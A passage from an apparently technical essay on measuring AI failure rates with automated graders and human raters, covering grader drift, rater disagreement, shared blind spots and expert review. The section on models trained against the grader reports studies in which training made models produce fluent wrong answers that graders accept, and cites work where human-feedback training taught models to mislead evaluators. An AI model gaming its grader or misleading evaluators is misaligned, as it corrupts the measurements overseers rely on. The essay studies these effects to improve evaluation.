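Changing the model's settings can have the same effect even if the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to guarantee how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one. If the developer calibrates the method with one model configuration and uses it with another, the distribution of scores can change and the guarantee may not hold.

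The definition of failure can also change over time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports how often the model responds badly to users in distress, warns that the company's definitions and measurement tools will change and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. To measure a trend across such a change, the developer needs people to relabel a random sample of old outputs under the new definition.

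Estimating a monthly failure rate requires labels drawn throughout that month, all made under the same instructions. Labels from earlier months can still help choose which outputs people review.

### Models trained against the grader

Drift is worst when the developer trains the model to get high scores from the grader. Training then rewards failures that the grader misses, so the model produces more of them. The grader's error rates can therefore become useless even if the grader doesn't change.

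Wang (2026) measured this on grade-school mathematics in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Two small models were trained with reinforcement learning on scores from graders that saw the question and the solution but not the correct answer. A grader missed a failure when it accepted a wrong answer. For the smaller model, the strongest of the main graders missed 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% in its later stages, while the weakest missed 45% before training and 99% in the later stages. The models' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points, and it fell under the weaker graders. The wrong solutions that graders accepted were often fluent, with one false step. In one, every line was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

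*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model using its own verdicts on its own answers. We can use the published figures to test two corrections based on labels from before training. The last three columns show failure rates, again counting wrong answers as failures.

| | True rate | Grader-reported rate | Corrected with the old average error | Corrected with the old r and f |
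|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 28% | 79% | 79% |
| After training | 80% | 6% | 57% | 8% |

The model hadn't improved, but both old corrections showed a large improvement. A developer relying on Rogan–Gladen would have reported that failures fell by 90%.

Using a different grader gave little protection. Graders from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel that accepted an answer only if three different models agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Zhou found a similar effect without any training, when the model wrote several answers and the grader picked the best. A developer who uses the grader to choose between versions of a model may therefore create the same problem on a smaller scale.

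One change that did work was making the grader commit to its own answer before judging the model's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This suits questions with a single checkable answer, but it is less clear how to apply it to a reply that might be harmful. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason freely and was right more than three quarters of the time, the gap between the grader's verdicts and the truth was much smaller.

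Fresh random labels remain valid however the model was trained, because the proof makes no assumptions about how the outputs were produced. Suppose training cuts the automated grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.10 while the model still fails 1% of the time. The reported failure rate falls from 2.88% to 2.08%, and subtracting the old bias of 1.88 percentage points gives 0.20%. A new sample of 600 flagged and 1,400 unflagged outputs still gives an estimate that averages 1%. Its standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.25 percentage points, slightly worse than ignoring the grader, because most failures are now among the unflagged outputs, where they are rare. People would find about 13 failures among those 1,400 outputs instead of one or two, which would be a clear warning that the grader has stopped working.

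### Raters who disagree

So far, H has been a fixed number for each output, but two people may judge the same output differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes an annotator's systematic bias from random error, and notes that in subjective areas such as toxicity, people often disagree because they mean different things by the term.

If the target is the average verdict of a specified group of raters, random disagreement among them causes no bias. Let h(x) be the share of raters in the group who would call output x a failure, and let θ be the average of h(x). If a rater drawn at random from the group labels each selected output, the label's expected value is h(x), so the proof still holds.

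Disagreement between raters adds variance. Suppose 2% of outputs are borderline, half of the raters would call each of these a failure, and all raters would pass the rest. The failure rate is 1%, and a single label has a variance of 0.0099 as before, but 0.005 of that comes from which rater saw the output. With this much noise, even a perfect grader would only halve the number of human labels needed. Labelling each output twice is rarely the best way to reduce the error. With 2,000 labels in total and no grader, labelling 1,000 outputs twice gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for labelling 2,000 outputs once.

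Using only one rater is riskier than using several. If the overall failure rates that different raters would report vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, one rater's leniency or strictness adds 0.3 points of standard error that more labels from that rater can't reduce. The total standard error is then 0.37 points, compared with 0.24 if ten randomly chosen raters share the work.

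Taking a majority vote among raters changes which failure rate is being estimated. Suppose that for 5% of outputs, one rater in five would call the output a failure, and that no rater would object to the rest. Averaging the raters' verdicts gives a failure rate of 1%. Taking the majority of three random raters gives 0.52%, and taking the majority of a very large panel gives effectively zero. The developer has to choose between these definitions before collecting labels, because whether a minority's objection counts as a failure cannot be decided statistically.

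Recent measurements show substantial disagreement about safety, mostly on difficult material. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance was desirable. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, ten people judged each sampled item against a written rule. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's model-generated labels for 88.1% of the simplest queries but only 72.6% of the replies. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for labeling prompts harmful or harmless, based on 225 prompts drawn from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

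Agreement can be higher with experts and a detailed protocol. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled 198 outputs from agents that operate phones, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. A third expert settled uncertain cases.

None of these figures gives the disagreement rate in ordinary traffic, where most outputs are plainly harmless. But they do show that people often disagree on the cases that determine a failure rate. Disagreement can also change with the model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, found that raters were more consistent on outputs from GPT-4o and Qwen Omni than on those from GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models. A developer who uses an earlier model's data to decide how many labels to collect may therefore need more than expected.

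### Failures that people miss too

Random disagreement averages out, but errors that most raters share do not. Let τ be the real failure rate, s the share of real failures that people recognise, and a the share of harmless outputs that they wrongly call failures. The human-graded rate is

θ = sτ + a(1 − τ),

the same formula that describes the automated grader. If the real rate is 1% and people miss 20% of failures but raise no false alarms, θ is 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. Every unbiased estimator in the earlier sections then averages 0.8%. Even if people graded all 100,000 outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 0.74% to 0.86% and exclude the real rate. False alarms matter at least as much when failures are rare. People who missed nothing but wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless outputs would put the rate at 1.5%.

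The correction can also remove correct information. If the automated grader flags 90% of the 200 failures that people miss, the correction counts those 180 flags as false and subtracts them.

There is some evidence of such shared errors. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations in which the majority of human annotators and the majority of three language models disagreed about the user's intent, and found two systematic mistakes by the annotators. The models were unanimous more often than the people, but that doesn't make them right, since models share errors too. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. Training can therefore enlarge people's blind spots, just as it can a grader's.

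Chew and Williams (2026) simulated the problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two people labelled a random tenth of 50,000 items, some of which were hard for both. When the standard correction used their majority verdict to estimate how the true label varied with another variable, its 95% intervals never contained the right answer. For the overall rate, the labellers' errors largely cancelled, so the average bias was below one percentage point. But the estimates spread up to three times as widely as the intervals implied, and the intervals contained the true rate only 43% to 82% of the time.

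Some methods try to estimate the real rate from several imperfect raters. Suppose two people grade all 100,000 outputs, each finds 800 failures, and 640 are on both lists. The second person found 80% of the failures the first person found. If their misses are independent, the second person presumably found 80% of all failures, so the real total is 800/0.8 = 1,000. But if both people overlook the same 200 failures, their lists are identical and the calculation gives 800. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) states the general condition for a method of this kind, which is that the raters' errors must be independent given the item's true label and recorded features. The condition fails if the raters share a blind spot that isn't recorded as a feature.

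### Expert review as a further step

If a panel of experts can recognise the failures that ordinary labellers miss, the developer can add it as another step in the finite ladder. Let A be the panel's verdict, and let a second coin ν, with known probability ρ, decide which of the labelled outputs the panel reviews. Each output gets the value

Z = G + (H − G)·ξ/π + (A − H)·ξν/(πρ),

which averages A whatever mistakes the grader and the first labellers make. Chew and Williams develop a refined version that predicts the expert verdict from the automated score and both human labels. In their simulations, its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Its typical error was 10–17% lower than that of an estimate using only the expert-reviewed items, provided that the ordinary labels were informative. When the labellers were poor and expert reviews scarce, the ordinary labels added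 almost nothing.

A repeat of the test used about 116,000 Wikipedia comments to estimate how personal attacks varied with whether the editor was logged in. Confidence intervals from standard corrections based on ordinary labels again never contained the target, while those from the version with expert review contained it in 97.5% of runs. The "expert" verdict was an estimate from a separate group of crowdworkers, so this tests the sampling method more than the value of expertise.

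Experts often review only the cases on which the first two labellers disagree. These cases deserve more attention, but Chew and Williams warn that cases of agreement also need some chance of review. Otherwise, the experts will never see a failure that both labellers missed.

In the running example, the best outputs to recheck are those that the grader flagged and people passed. The pool contains 2,160 of these, of which 180 (8.3%) are real failures under the assumptions above. If experts review 100 of those that people have already labelled, the estimate rises by 0.18 points on average, from 0.80% to 0.98%. This adds about 0.06 points of noise. The remaining 20 failures are among some 97,000 outputs that both the grader and people passed. Having experts review another 100 outputs, chosen at random from this group, would remove the last 0.02 points of bias but add 0.14 points of noise. A developer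 might reasonably leave that bias in place and report it, although its size would be unknown in a real evaluation.

Correcting the grader's scores with the panel's labels doesn't remove the panel's own errors. Chew and Williams show that their estimate inherits any bias in the expert verdict. For some failures, such as code that doesn't work, a later test can reveal what the experts missed. Where no such test exists, the failure rate is the share of outputs that the final verdict would count as failures.
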